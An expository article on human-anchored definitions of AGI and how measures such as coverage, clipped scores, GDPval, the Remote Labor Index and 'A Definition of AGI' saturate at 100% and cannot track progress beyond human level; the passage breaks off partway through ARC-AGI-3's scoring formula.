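# Definitions of AGI that stop at human level, and how to measure AI beyond it

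## What a human-anchored definition of AGI is made of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with roughly the breadth of ability that a person has. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow systems, such as chess programs, that do one job very well and nothing else. Several of the largest AI companies name AGI as their goal, but researchers and companies disagree about what would count as reaching it. Most of their definitions are human-anchored, meaning that they set the standard by what some group of people can do. A human-anchored definition gives either a yes-or-no answer or a score that stops rising once the system meets the human standard in every area. Researchers call a system that is far above people at nearly all tasks artificial superintelligence (ASI). A score that has stopped rising can't show how far a system has progressed toward ASI.

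### Early wordings

Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper about how new technology might change war. He meant AI systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where the work would otherwise need a human mind. His examples were running a mine or a factory, piloting an aircraft and planning a battle. He argued that merely reproducing human intelligence would probably mean surpassing human capability, because a machine does not tire and its makers can copy it without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. He also thought it realistic that AI would evolve through unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence".

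The paper was soon forgotten, as Kahn recounts in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026), and the term spread through a book instead. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on broadly capable AI and had no good title. "Real AI" seemed too controversial. "Strong AI" implied that everybody else's systems were weak, and it was already the name of a philosophical thesis about machine minds. Shane Legg, who later cofounded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence", unaware of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001.

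The book's own definition required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve new ones. It did not compare machines with people. That comparison came with a looser wording, usually credited to Legg and Goertzel, which is the best-known human-anchored definition. Under it, an AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive things people can typically do. Legg has called this "the natural minimum bar" in an interview that Kahn quotes.

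### Four choices

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and criticized the Legg and Goertzel wording for leaving open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds another hidden parameter, the conditions of access and effort under which people compare AI with humans. Every human-anchored definition settles these three points and a fourth, how to combine the results, either openly or by default.

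A human-anchored definition of AGI first needs a set of tasks. Among the company definitions compared in *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), Microsoft's covers all tasks, Google's covers most cognitive tasks, and the one in OpenAI's Charter covers most economically valuable work. Most definitions leave out physical work, though the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which requires a robot body, in his list of tests. A list of tasks also carries weights, even if nobody writes them down. For example, a list of fifty coding problems and one test of social understanding, all counted equally, mainly measures coding.

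A human-anchored definition also depends on which people AI is compared with. Fletcher and Khan observe that "humans" might mean the best person at each task, a randomly selected person, an average over humanity, or many people together.

- Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.
- Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so that its written English competes with the English of literate, fluent adults.
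- *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes the well-educated individual as its model and expressly excludes a "superhuman aggregate" of all such individuals.

These groups can differ greatly in ability. The median adult cannot translate Finnish, but the median adult who has learned it can. The choice of group is easy to overlook, as research on video games shows. Since the 2010s, researchers have tested learning systems on a set of 57 Atari games and compared the results with a "human" baseline. *GDI* (2021) objects that this baseline is far from representing the best human player, which makes claims of superhuman play misleading.

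Besides choosing whose performance sets the standard, a definition has to say what counts as meeting it. A machine that only equals people meets Google's wording ("at least as capable") but not OpenAI's ("outperform"). METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the term for AI that automates most non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. The comparison also depends on tools and time. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions, response format and external tools, and they would measure speed separately. The standard also needs a date, because better technology and schooling make people more capable and so raise the human threshold, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*. In their extreme case, people could match a superintelligence on any task by building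 one and giving it the task. They rule this out by tying AGI to roughly the median performance of today's individuals.

The last part of the definition is the rule for combining results. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and look for a system above the human median on every one, so a system with a single weak faculty falls short. Morris and colleagues ask only for "most" cognitive tasks. Others average the results, so a strong result can make up for a weak one.

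The choice of definition alone can decide whether a system counts as AGI. Aguilera Briones tested one claim against five families of definition: that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under the family based on task performance, failed under three others, and could not be judged under the economic family without evidence about labour. One person picked the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is weak evidence about the systems. It still shows that the result can change when only the definition changes.

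### The three basic forms

Suppose a definition lists n tasks, numbered i = 1, 2, …, n. The machine's result on task i is mᵢ, and the human standard is hᵢ. Both are positive, and higher is better. Each task has a weight wᵢ, which is never negative, and the weights add up to 1. The sign Σ means a sum over all the tasks.

Coverage is the weighted share of tasks on which the machine meets the human standard:

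C = Σ wᵢ · [mᵢ ≥ hᵢ]

The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. A definition that requires the machine to beat people, not just match them, uses > instead of ≥.

The clipped score gives partial credit below the standard:

S = Σ wᵢ · min(1, mᵢ / hᵢ)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. A machine that reaches half the human standard on a task gets half the credit, and one that reaches ten times the standard gets the same full credit as one that just meets it.

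A percentile places the machine among the people. For a reference group of N people,

Pᵢ = (number of people whose result on task i is mᵢ or lower) / N

which is the share of the group that the machine outperforms or ties with. The tasks then need combining, either by the weighted average Σ wᵢ · Pᵢ or by taking the lowest Pᵢ.

None of these measures can exceed 1, or 100%. The bracket in C and the "min" in S are each at most 1, and so is Pᵢ, because it is a share of N people. If the weights add up to 1, a weighted average of numbers that are at most 1 is also at most 1, and so is the lowest of those numbers. This holds for any list of tasks, any group of people and any machine. A measure's cap is the highest value that its construction allows.

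Suppose the human standard on each task is the score of the best person in the reference group, and that this score is always 100 points. System A scores 100 on every task, and System B scores 1,000.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 100% |
| Clipped score | 100% | 100% |
| Percentile | 100% | 100% |
| Plain average of mᵢ / hᵢ | 100% | 1,000% |

The percentile row depends on using the best person as the standard. If the median person were the standard, A would score near 50% and B would score higher, by an amount that depends on how widely people vary. The cap would be the same, but the tie would come further up, between B and any other system that had passed the best person on every task.

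Clipping is useful for measuring breadth because it stops very high scores on some tasks from making up for failures on others, though the last row of the table may make it look like a mistake. For Atari games, Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, divide an agent's margin over random play by the human baseline's margin and clip the result to between 0 and 1. Of the six agents they compare, MuZero has the highest unclipped average, 5,662% of the human margin. It had enormous scores in games like Beam Rider (27,469%) but did no better than random play in Venture, and its clipped average is the lowest of the six, at 89.92%. Their own agent, Agent57, has a lower unclipped average of 4,766% but beats the human baseline in all 57 games, so its clipped average is 100%.

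Two agents that beat the human baseline in all 57 games have the same coverage and the same clipped average of 100%, however much they differ in how fast they learn or how well they end up playing. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the baseline in every game. Two years later, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) needed 390 million. Badia and colleagues had already warned that Agent57's 100% "by no means marks the end of Atari research", since MuZero's results showed that much better average play was possible.

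### Threshold, scale and limit

People put a figure like 100% to three uses that are easy to run together.

When a definition serves as a threshold, the question is whether a system has crossed it. A and B both have, so the tie between them does no harm. Legg's minimum bar is a threshold. Genewein and colleagues treat AGI in much the same way, as a region around the median human on a continuum of intelligence, and they see no need to fix its exact position as long as ASI lies well above it.

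A scale is a quantity for comparing systems, so it has to distinguish between them over the range that matters. The clipped score does this below the human standard, and percentiles do it up to the best person in the group. Beyond those limits, both measures are saturated, meaning they give every system the same top score.

A task's limit is the best result possible on it, whoever does the measuring. In the Atari game Skiing, the best achievable score is −3,272, against −4,336.9 for the human baseline and −17,098.1 for random play, according to Badia and colleagues. A perfect player would therefore reach (17,098.1 − 3,272) / (17,098.1 − 4,336.9), or about 108% of the human margin over random play, which leaves almost no room above the human baseline. In Beam Rider, MuZero's margin was nearly 275 times the human one. Yet a perfect game of Skiing and MuZero's Beam Rider result both get a clipped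 score of 100%, so the clipped score alone doesn't show where the limit lies.

### Why people became the yardstick

Human beings are the only example of general intelligence that nearly everyone accepts, and their performance can be observed. Researchers can set a standard by recording how people do on a set of tasks, without having to say what intelligence is. Alan Turing avoided defining it in 1950 by proposing a game in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text. Human results also make different tasks comparable, since a points total in one game can't be compared with a time in another until both are measured against a common reference. Badia and colleagues keep the human benchmark, despite doubts about how good its players were, as a guide to "reasonable performance" across very different games. People also care about whether AI reaches human level. A system with all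 the cognitive capabilities of humans would mark "a historic moment", in the words of Burnell and colleagues, and would have countless uses.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contends that "human" is ill-defined as a comparator, because people differ in education, culture and tools, and because there is no canonical set of tasks or agreed way to aggregate abilities. Researchers can answer much of this by naming a sample, fixing the tools and giving everyone the same tasks. The comparison then has a definite result, even if another sample would have given a different one. Those choices don't answer the paper's other objection, that human competence reflects adaptation to a narrow ecological and cultural range of tasks, so matching people perfectly would not show that a machine is general. Goertzel conceded something similar when he explained the name in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, writing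 that no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human performance is "the natural reference point for progress". It argues that human intelligence is a collection of specialised capabilities shaped by selective pressures, and that there is no reason to expect the most capable machines to have the same mix. It proposes measuring how quickly and efficiently a system learns important new skills, including skills that no person has.

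## Definitions by share of economically valuable work

A definition of AGI needs a list of tasks, and the labour market provides one, along with what people are paid to do them. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, used it in 2005 for his "employment test", which he proposed as a replacement for the Turing test. A machine passes if it can do the jobs that people do for pay. Nilsson's lecture slides give receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer as sample jobs, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so the test includes physical as well as mental work. *What is AGI?* (2013), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranks the employment test as more demanding than a test in which a robot enrols at a university and earns a degree.

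The best-known definition of this kind is in OpenAI's Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter dates from April 2018, when The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on it. The Charter uses the definition as a threshold for cooperation. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing and help, typically once that project has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The definition later played a role in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft too. OpenAI published new principles in 2026 that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but the Charter's wording remains the usual reference for economic definitions.

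### What the wording leaves open

"Most" presumably means more than half, but half of all tasks, half of all working hours and half of all wages are different amounts of work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, and that those tasks make up 34% of working hours. Robots and language models together can reach about 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time, which would seem to count as "most". But robots can do most of their share only in limited settings, and they are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks.

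Whether 80% or 0.3% is the relevant figure depends on what "outperform" means, which could be quality, speed, price or some mixture of them. A robot that cleans a room as well as a person but at twenty times the cost is equal on quality and much worse on price. An employer would care about the price, though someone who wants to know what machines can do might not.

"Economically valuable" is narrower than "valuable". Raising one's own children and caring for a sick parent are unpaid, so they count for little or nothing if tasks are weighted by wages. The price of the same task also varies by country and year. The phrase doesn't exclude physical work, but most attempts to measure the idea leave it out.

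The definition doesn't specify how much instruction and checking a "highly autonomous" system may receive. The plural "systems" also makes it unclear whether one system has to do most of the work, or whether a thousand specialised programs would qualify if each did a small part. The second reading is much easier to satisfy, and it loses most of the meaning of "general".

Even with these questions settled, the Charter's test doesn't measure how much better than people a system is. It measures coverage, with each task weighted by its share of the total value of work, and a system counts as AGI if its coverage is above 50%. Suppose contract translation makes up 1% of the value of all work. A system that translates contracts slightly better than professionals adds one percentage point to coverage. A system that translates them flawlessly, in a second, and finds the legal mistakes in the original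 adds the same amount. Coverage can keep rising past 50% as machines take over more tasks, but it cannot exceed 100%.

### GDPval

OpenAI researchers built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that follows this idea fairly closely. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60% of an occupation's tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

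For 220 of the tasks, other professionals from the same occupation graded the results. Graders saw the request and ranked the products without being told which came from a person. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the grader found the AI's product at least as good as the expert's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at release, 47.6%.

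OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal follow-up with longer projects from consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The gain alone doesn't show how close either model is to 50% or 100%. According to an October 2026 article by the news site EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. The article concludes that whether the model meets the Charter's economic definition remains open.

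It is tempting to read 50% on GDPval as the point where AI does half of the work as well as people. There are two problems with that. Ties count in the AI's favour, so if an AI and an expert are equally good and graders call a tie in a share t of comparisons, the AI scores

(1 − t)/2 + t = (1 + t)/2

With ties in 10% of comparisons, equality gives 55%, not 50%.

The larger problem is that the score averages over comparisons. A system that wins half of its comparisons on every task scores 50%, and so does one that always wins on half of the tasks and always loses on the rest. Only the second outperforms experts on any task. Patwardhan and colleagues found a mixture of the two patterns, with some occupations in which every model did badly and others in which several models were close to the experts.

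A score of 100% would mean that no grader ever preferred the expert's product, so any better system would also score 100%. Scores may flatten out below that, because graders disagree and even an excellent system would probably lose some comparisons. Two human graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. When a second group of experts reviewed GPT-5 products that had lost, they rated the model's version better about 23% of the time.

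Patwardhan and colleagues list "No 'upper limit'" among the advantages of their method, arguing that stronger and stronger models can replace the human expert as the opponent. The win rate against the human expert cannot exceed 100%, so changing the opponent would keep the test useful. But the test would then lose its human standard, because a 60% win rate against last year's best model does not by itself measure performance relative to human work.

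The win rate also leaves out speed and cost, which depend heavily on how much checking the AI's work needs. GPT-5 produced its answers 90 times faster than the experts and at 1/474 of the cost. If an expert has to review each answer and redo the unsatisfactory ones, the process is only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper than having experts do all the work. This difference matters for a definition that requires "highly autonomous" systems.

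GDPval also leaves out physical work and any task that needs extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people. Its requests are unusually complete, and GPT-5's results got worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their length on average, so that the model had to work out more of the context itself. A perfect score would show that AI can match experts at well-specified office tasks, but not that it can do most economically valuable work.

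### The Remote Labor Index

Whole freelance projects were much harder. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 of them, mainly by buying past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production, game development and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the product the professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set cost $143,991.

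Three trained evaluators compare the AI's product with the professional's and decide by majority vote. They use three grades:

1. A reasonable client would not accept the AI's product as the commissioned work.
2. The AI's product fulfils the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The AI's product is acceptable and also better overall than the professional's.

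The automation rate is the share of projects graded 2 or 3. The evaluators record whether the AI exceeded the human standard, but the automation rate gives both grades equal weight.

When the Remote Labor Index was released, the best agent was Manus, from Butterfly Effect, with an automation rate of 2.5%. GPT-5 managed 1.7%, although it had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval. Many of the failures on the Remote Labor Index were basic, such as corrupt files or an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Both tests compare AI with professionals on economically valuable work, but the choice of work determined whether GPT-5 seemed to be approaching human experts or could do almost none of the tasks.

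The share of work a model completes can also depend on how the projects are weighted. At release, Grok 4 completed more of the projects than GPT-5, 2.1% against 1.7%, but the projects GPT-5 completed had cost clients more, $1,180 against $858. With so few completed projects, one expensive commission can reverse the order, so these figures don't settle which model is better. But they show that "most work" isn't a definite quantity until someone chooses the weights.

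The latest results are from July 2026, according to the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports an automation rate of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%, but it covered only 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

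Part of this rise comes from how the Center for AI Safety now runs the models. It gives them professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticises the work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. Scale AI, which runs the evaluations, gives the original budget as $30 per project on its results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The limit is now $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Since half of the projects cost $200 or less when a freelancer did them, an agent that spends its full $150 won't always be cheaper. The automation rate doesn't reflect this, because a project counts as automated if the product is good enough, whatever the agent spent on it.

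Every project gets a single verdict, so 50% has a more direct meaning here than on GDPval. It means AI can deliver acceptable work on half of these projects, but not on half of all remote work, because the set excludes teamwork, tutoring and other jobs that involve talking with the client. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a perfect score might still underperform people at the excluded work. The automation rate also couldn't distinguish between systems that score 100%, even if one only just satisfied clients and another produced better films and buildings than any freelancer could. The researchers also publish a rating on which systems can exceed the human baseline of 1,000, but it works by comparing AI products with each other.

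Both benchmarks depend on expensive human judgement, which has no good substitute so far. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its ratings matched those of human evaluators on earlier models. Its ratings then put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the rate human evaluators found. One of GPT-5.5's attractive architectural renderings came from an image generator and didn't match its 3D model, which a judge notices only by opening the 3D file.

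A model can also score well and still produce work that an employer would reject. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, with partial credit for meeting about two-thirds of the grading criteria. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the successors of both leaders, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee. An economic definition has to specify whether a high partial score is enough or the work must meet an employer's standard, and the Charter's word "outperform" suggests the latter.

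### When AI makes work cheaper

Economic definitions weight tasks by price, or by something that depends on price, and AI can change prices. Suppose an economy has three tasks, worth 50, 30 and 20. If AI takes over the first two, it covers (50 + 30)/100 = 80% of the work by value.

Competition between AI providers then cuts the price of those two tasks by 90%, to 5 and 3. The third task still costs 20, and people buy the same amount of everything as before. Total spending is now 28, of which AI's tasks account for 8. AI's share has fallen from 80% to about 29% (8/28), even though it is doing the same work.

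By the Charter's standard, this AI did "most" of the valuable work before the price cut and doesn't do most of it afterwards. If AI covers a share C of the work at the old prices, and its tasks then become cheaper by a fraction d, its share at the new prices is

C′ = (1 − d)C / [(1 − d)C + (1 − C)]

For C′ to exceed one half, C must exceed 1/(2 − d). With a price cut of 90%, AI would have to cover about 91% of the work, valued at the old prices, to account for most of its value at the new ones. With a cut of 99%, it would have to cover about 99%.

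Mazeika and colleagues propose another measure, "autoflation", which is how much cheaper a fixed set of projects becomes when each goes to the cheapest worker who can do it acceptably, human or AI. If pᵢ is the human price of project i and aᵢ is the lowest cost at which any AI completes it (infinite if none can), then

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(pᵢ, aᵢ) / Σ pᵢ

Here are the three measures for the same example, assuming that AI providers charge the same price as humans at first and that prices then fall as costs fall.

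| Measure | AI at human prices | 90% cheaper | 99% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage at the old prices | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI's share of current spending | 80% | 29% | 4% |
| Autoflation | 0% | 72% | 79% |

Coverage at the old prices does not reflect the improvement. It would reach 100% if AI took over the third task, and could then rise no further. AI's share of current spending falls as AI gets cheaper, so using it to measure ability would make the technology appear to be getting worse. Autoflation rises as AI gets cheaper. It can even separate two systems that both do everything, since one that costs 1% of the human price scores 99% and one that costs 0.1% scores 99.9%. But it tracks cost, so a product far better than the professional's counts the same as a barely acceptable one at the same cost.

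The 29% depends on people buying the same amount as before. If they responded to the lower prices by buying ten times as much of the first two tasks, spending on those tasks would return to 50 and 30, and AI's share would return to 80%. The share would then have gone from 80% to 29% and back with no change in what the AI can do for a given customer. AI's share of spending also doesn't measure how much extra output AI produces.

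Researchers can avoid these swings by fixing prices at some date. The Remote Labor Index, for example, values each project at what the freelancer charged, in most known cases within the past five years. Fixed prices make results from different years comparable. The list of work is fixed along with the prices, so the measure will eventually reach its cap.

### New kinds of work

One could object that the list of economically valuable work keeps changing. When machines take over a job, people find other paid work, so there is always some work that machines haven't mastered. If the definition keeps adding this new work, coverage may never settle at 100%, which would leave the measure without a fixed endpoint.

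Some evidence suggests that the list is already changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients now want a different mix of services from freelancers, combine skills in new ways, and budget more for projects involving AI. Mazeika and colleagues give the older example of people who did calculations for a living before electronic calculators. The machines took over that job, and the workers learned other skills, for which a calculator was no use.

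But if the list of tasks keeps growing, coverage reflects changes in the economy as well as changes in the AI. Suppose the three tasks are at their original prices again, and AI covers 80 out of 100. If people invent a fourth kind of work worth another 100, which AI can't do, the same AI's coverage drops to 80/200, or 40%. If demand for the fourth task then disappears, coverage returns to 80%.

The growing list doesn't remove the cap either, because a system can still reach 100% coverage of the work that exists on a given date. How long it stays there depends on how quickly it can learn new jobs. Mazeika and colleagues expect that an AI able to automate all current remote work, and not merely fitted to the test projects, would have many general human skills and could therefore automate new jobs as they arise. If they are right, coverage would dip when a new occupation appears and soon return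 to 100%. It would then give some indication of how fast the labour market is changing, but very little of how the most capable systems differ.

New work that only machines can do fits these measures even less well. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare the machine's work with a human's, and value each task by human working time or a human price. If no person could design a certain drug or prove a certain theorem, there is no human work to compare with and no human time or price to set the value. One could count such work as an automatic win for the machine, but then wins at the same price would count equally, however hard the work was, and a harder theorem may well sell for less than an easier drug.

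Coverage could also stay below 100% for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. Anthropic found that the work out of reach for both robots and language models is either highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that today's robots lack, and it lists people's preferences and regulation among the further barriers to automation by robots. If parents insist on a human teacher, or the law requires a human judge, AI won't take over that work however good it becomes. A gap that remains for these reasons isn't evidence that AI has stopped improving.

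## Percentage scores on batteries of human mental abilities

Psychologists have tested people's mental abilities for more than a century, and their tests provide a list of tasks that doesn't depend on wages. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors used these tests to build a percentage score for AI. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, requires an AGI to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning the breadth and depth of that person's skills. An AI that scores 100% counts as AGI.

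### From human testing to an AGI score

The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at remembering lists of digits also tend to be good at remembering lists of words, psychologists using the method attribute both results to a shared ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as working memory below it, and many narrow abilities, such as associative memory, at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most empirically validated model of human intelligence, but also cite psychologists who criticise it.

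"A Definition of AGI" scores AI models on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10% of the total score. It applies this test to OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Ability (maximum 10%) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding, producing and correcting text | 6% | 10% |
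| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning from new experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
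| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Evaluators award each 10% in small pieces, and the rules differ from one narrow ability to the next.

- Algebra is worth 2%. A system gets 1% for solving problems at the level of the SAT, a US university entrance test, and another 1% for problems from school competitions. A score above 90% on the algebra part of a benchmark called MATH is enough for both, provided that the system hasn't memorised the answers.
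- Science is also worth 2%. The top mark in an Advanced Placement exam, which US pupils take at the end of a university-level course, earns 1% in physics, chemistry or biology. Top marks in two of these subjects earn 2%, and a third subject adds nothing.
- For induction, evaluators use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern. A system below the human median gets nothing, one between the 50th and 90th percentiles gets 1%, and one at or above the 90th gets 2%. They run the test once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, so induction is worth 4% in all.
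- Speech recognition earns 2% if the system gets fewer than 5.83% of words wrong in clear recordings, which is the human error rate. It earns another 2% for beating the human rate of 12.69% in harder ones.

The score roughly measures how many human standards a machine meets, with some partial credit for getting partway to each. The standards vary. Speed tests compare the machine with the average well-educated adult, while full marks for induction require a place in the top tenth. Nine out of ten people in the comparison group would therefore lose points on induction, so a real graduate could easily score below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, not simply somebody with a degree.

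The score is also defined by tasks, not by an automatic benchmark, and evaluators can use whatever tests are best at the time. This makes it harder for a company to raise its model's score by training on one fixed set of questions, but two careful evaluators can arrive at different totals.

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Ten of those points were for seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, which evaluators test by giving the system new information and asking about it in a separate session, in some cases after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. Both also scored zero out of four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up.

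In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave total scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and none for 2026 models. Adam Khoja, one of the paper's co-authors, forecasts a 50% chance that a company will have publicly released a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030 (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025, *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*). He expects ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps, but thinks long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough.

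### Where the score stops rising

GPT-5's total of 57% in 2025 included the full 10% for mathematics, so getting better at mathematics could not raise its score. It earned the full 10% by showing the skills of a very good student, including school competition problems, undergraduate probability and multivariable calculus.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, goes much further, with research-level problems in its Tier 4. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best Tier 4 score rose from about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 98%.

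The two scores come from different versions of the test. The original Tier 4 had 50 problems, and the version Epoch AI published in June 2026 has 43, after a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the rise could come from better questions and answer keys, but dealing with errors in that share of problems can't by itself raise a score from 5% to 97.6%.

This improvement does not change the AGI score. A model that solves one research problem in twenty and a model that solves nearly all of them both get 10% for mathematics, as long as they also have GPT-5's more ordinary skills. The tests behind each 2% have their own thresholds, so the gain is lost before the ten abilities are added up. Even a system with a low total can therefore be far above the human standard in some areas without scoring higher for it.

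Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 are now close to the maximum as well, but that maximum depends on the number of problems, not on a human standard. Epoch AI could add harder problems without changing what the test is meant to measure. If evaluators added research problems to the AGI score, a well-educated adult would no longer get full marks, and the score would no longer match its definition.

Speed is scored similarly, on ten simple abilities worth 1% each. A system gets each point if it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned points for reading, writing and basic arithmetic. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as "much faster than humans" at reading, writing and mathematics but slower at certain tasks that involve sound, images or using a computer.

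One way to test reading speed is to measure how long a model takes to start answering after it receives a text of 100,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 75,000 English words. A person reading 250 words per minute would take about five hours to read that text. A model that starts answering after a minute is 300 times faster, and one that starts after a second is 18,000 times faster, but both get the same 1% for reading speed.

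Greater ability can even lower a system's score here. Unnecessary "thinking" counts toward the time limit, so a model that reasons at length before pressing a button may lose the point for reaction time, even if such reasoning helps it prove theorems.

Hendrycks and colleagues allow for intelligence beyond the level that scores 100%. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they define superintelligence separately, as an AI whose mental abilities far exceed people's in almost every area that matters. They give no test or score for it, and on their scale it would get the same 100% as a system that has only just become AGI.

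### ARC-AGI-3 and the count of human actions

Adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback and abandon it when the rule changes, counts for only 1% of the AGI score, and GPT-5 didn't earn that 1%. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests a related ability in much more detail. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and intends the test to measure how far AI still falls short of that.

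Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has several levels. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that nobody tells players the rules or even the goal. Players have to find out what their actions do, infer what counts as winning and then carry out a plan. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge from elsewhere helps little. The main set for testing the leading models, called the semi-private set, has 55 games.

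Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them could finish. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least two of the ten people finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all. For each level, the foundation set the human baseline at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, it used the higher of the two middle counts.

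If the baseline is h actions and the AI needs a actions, the AI's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

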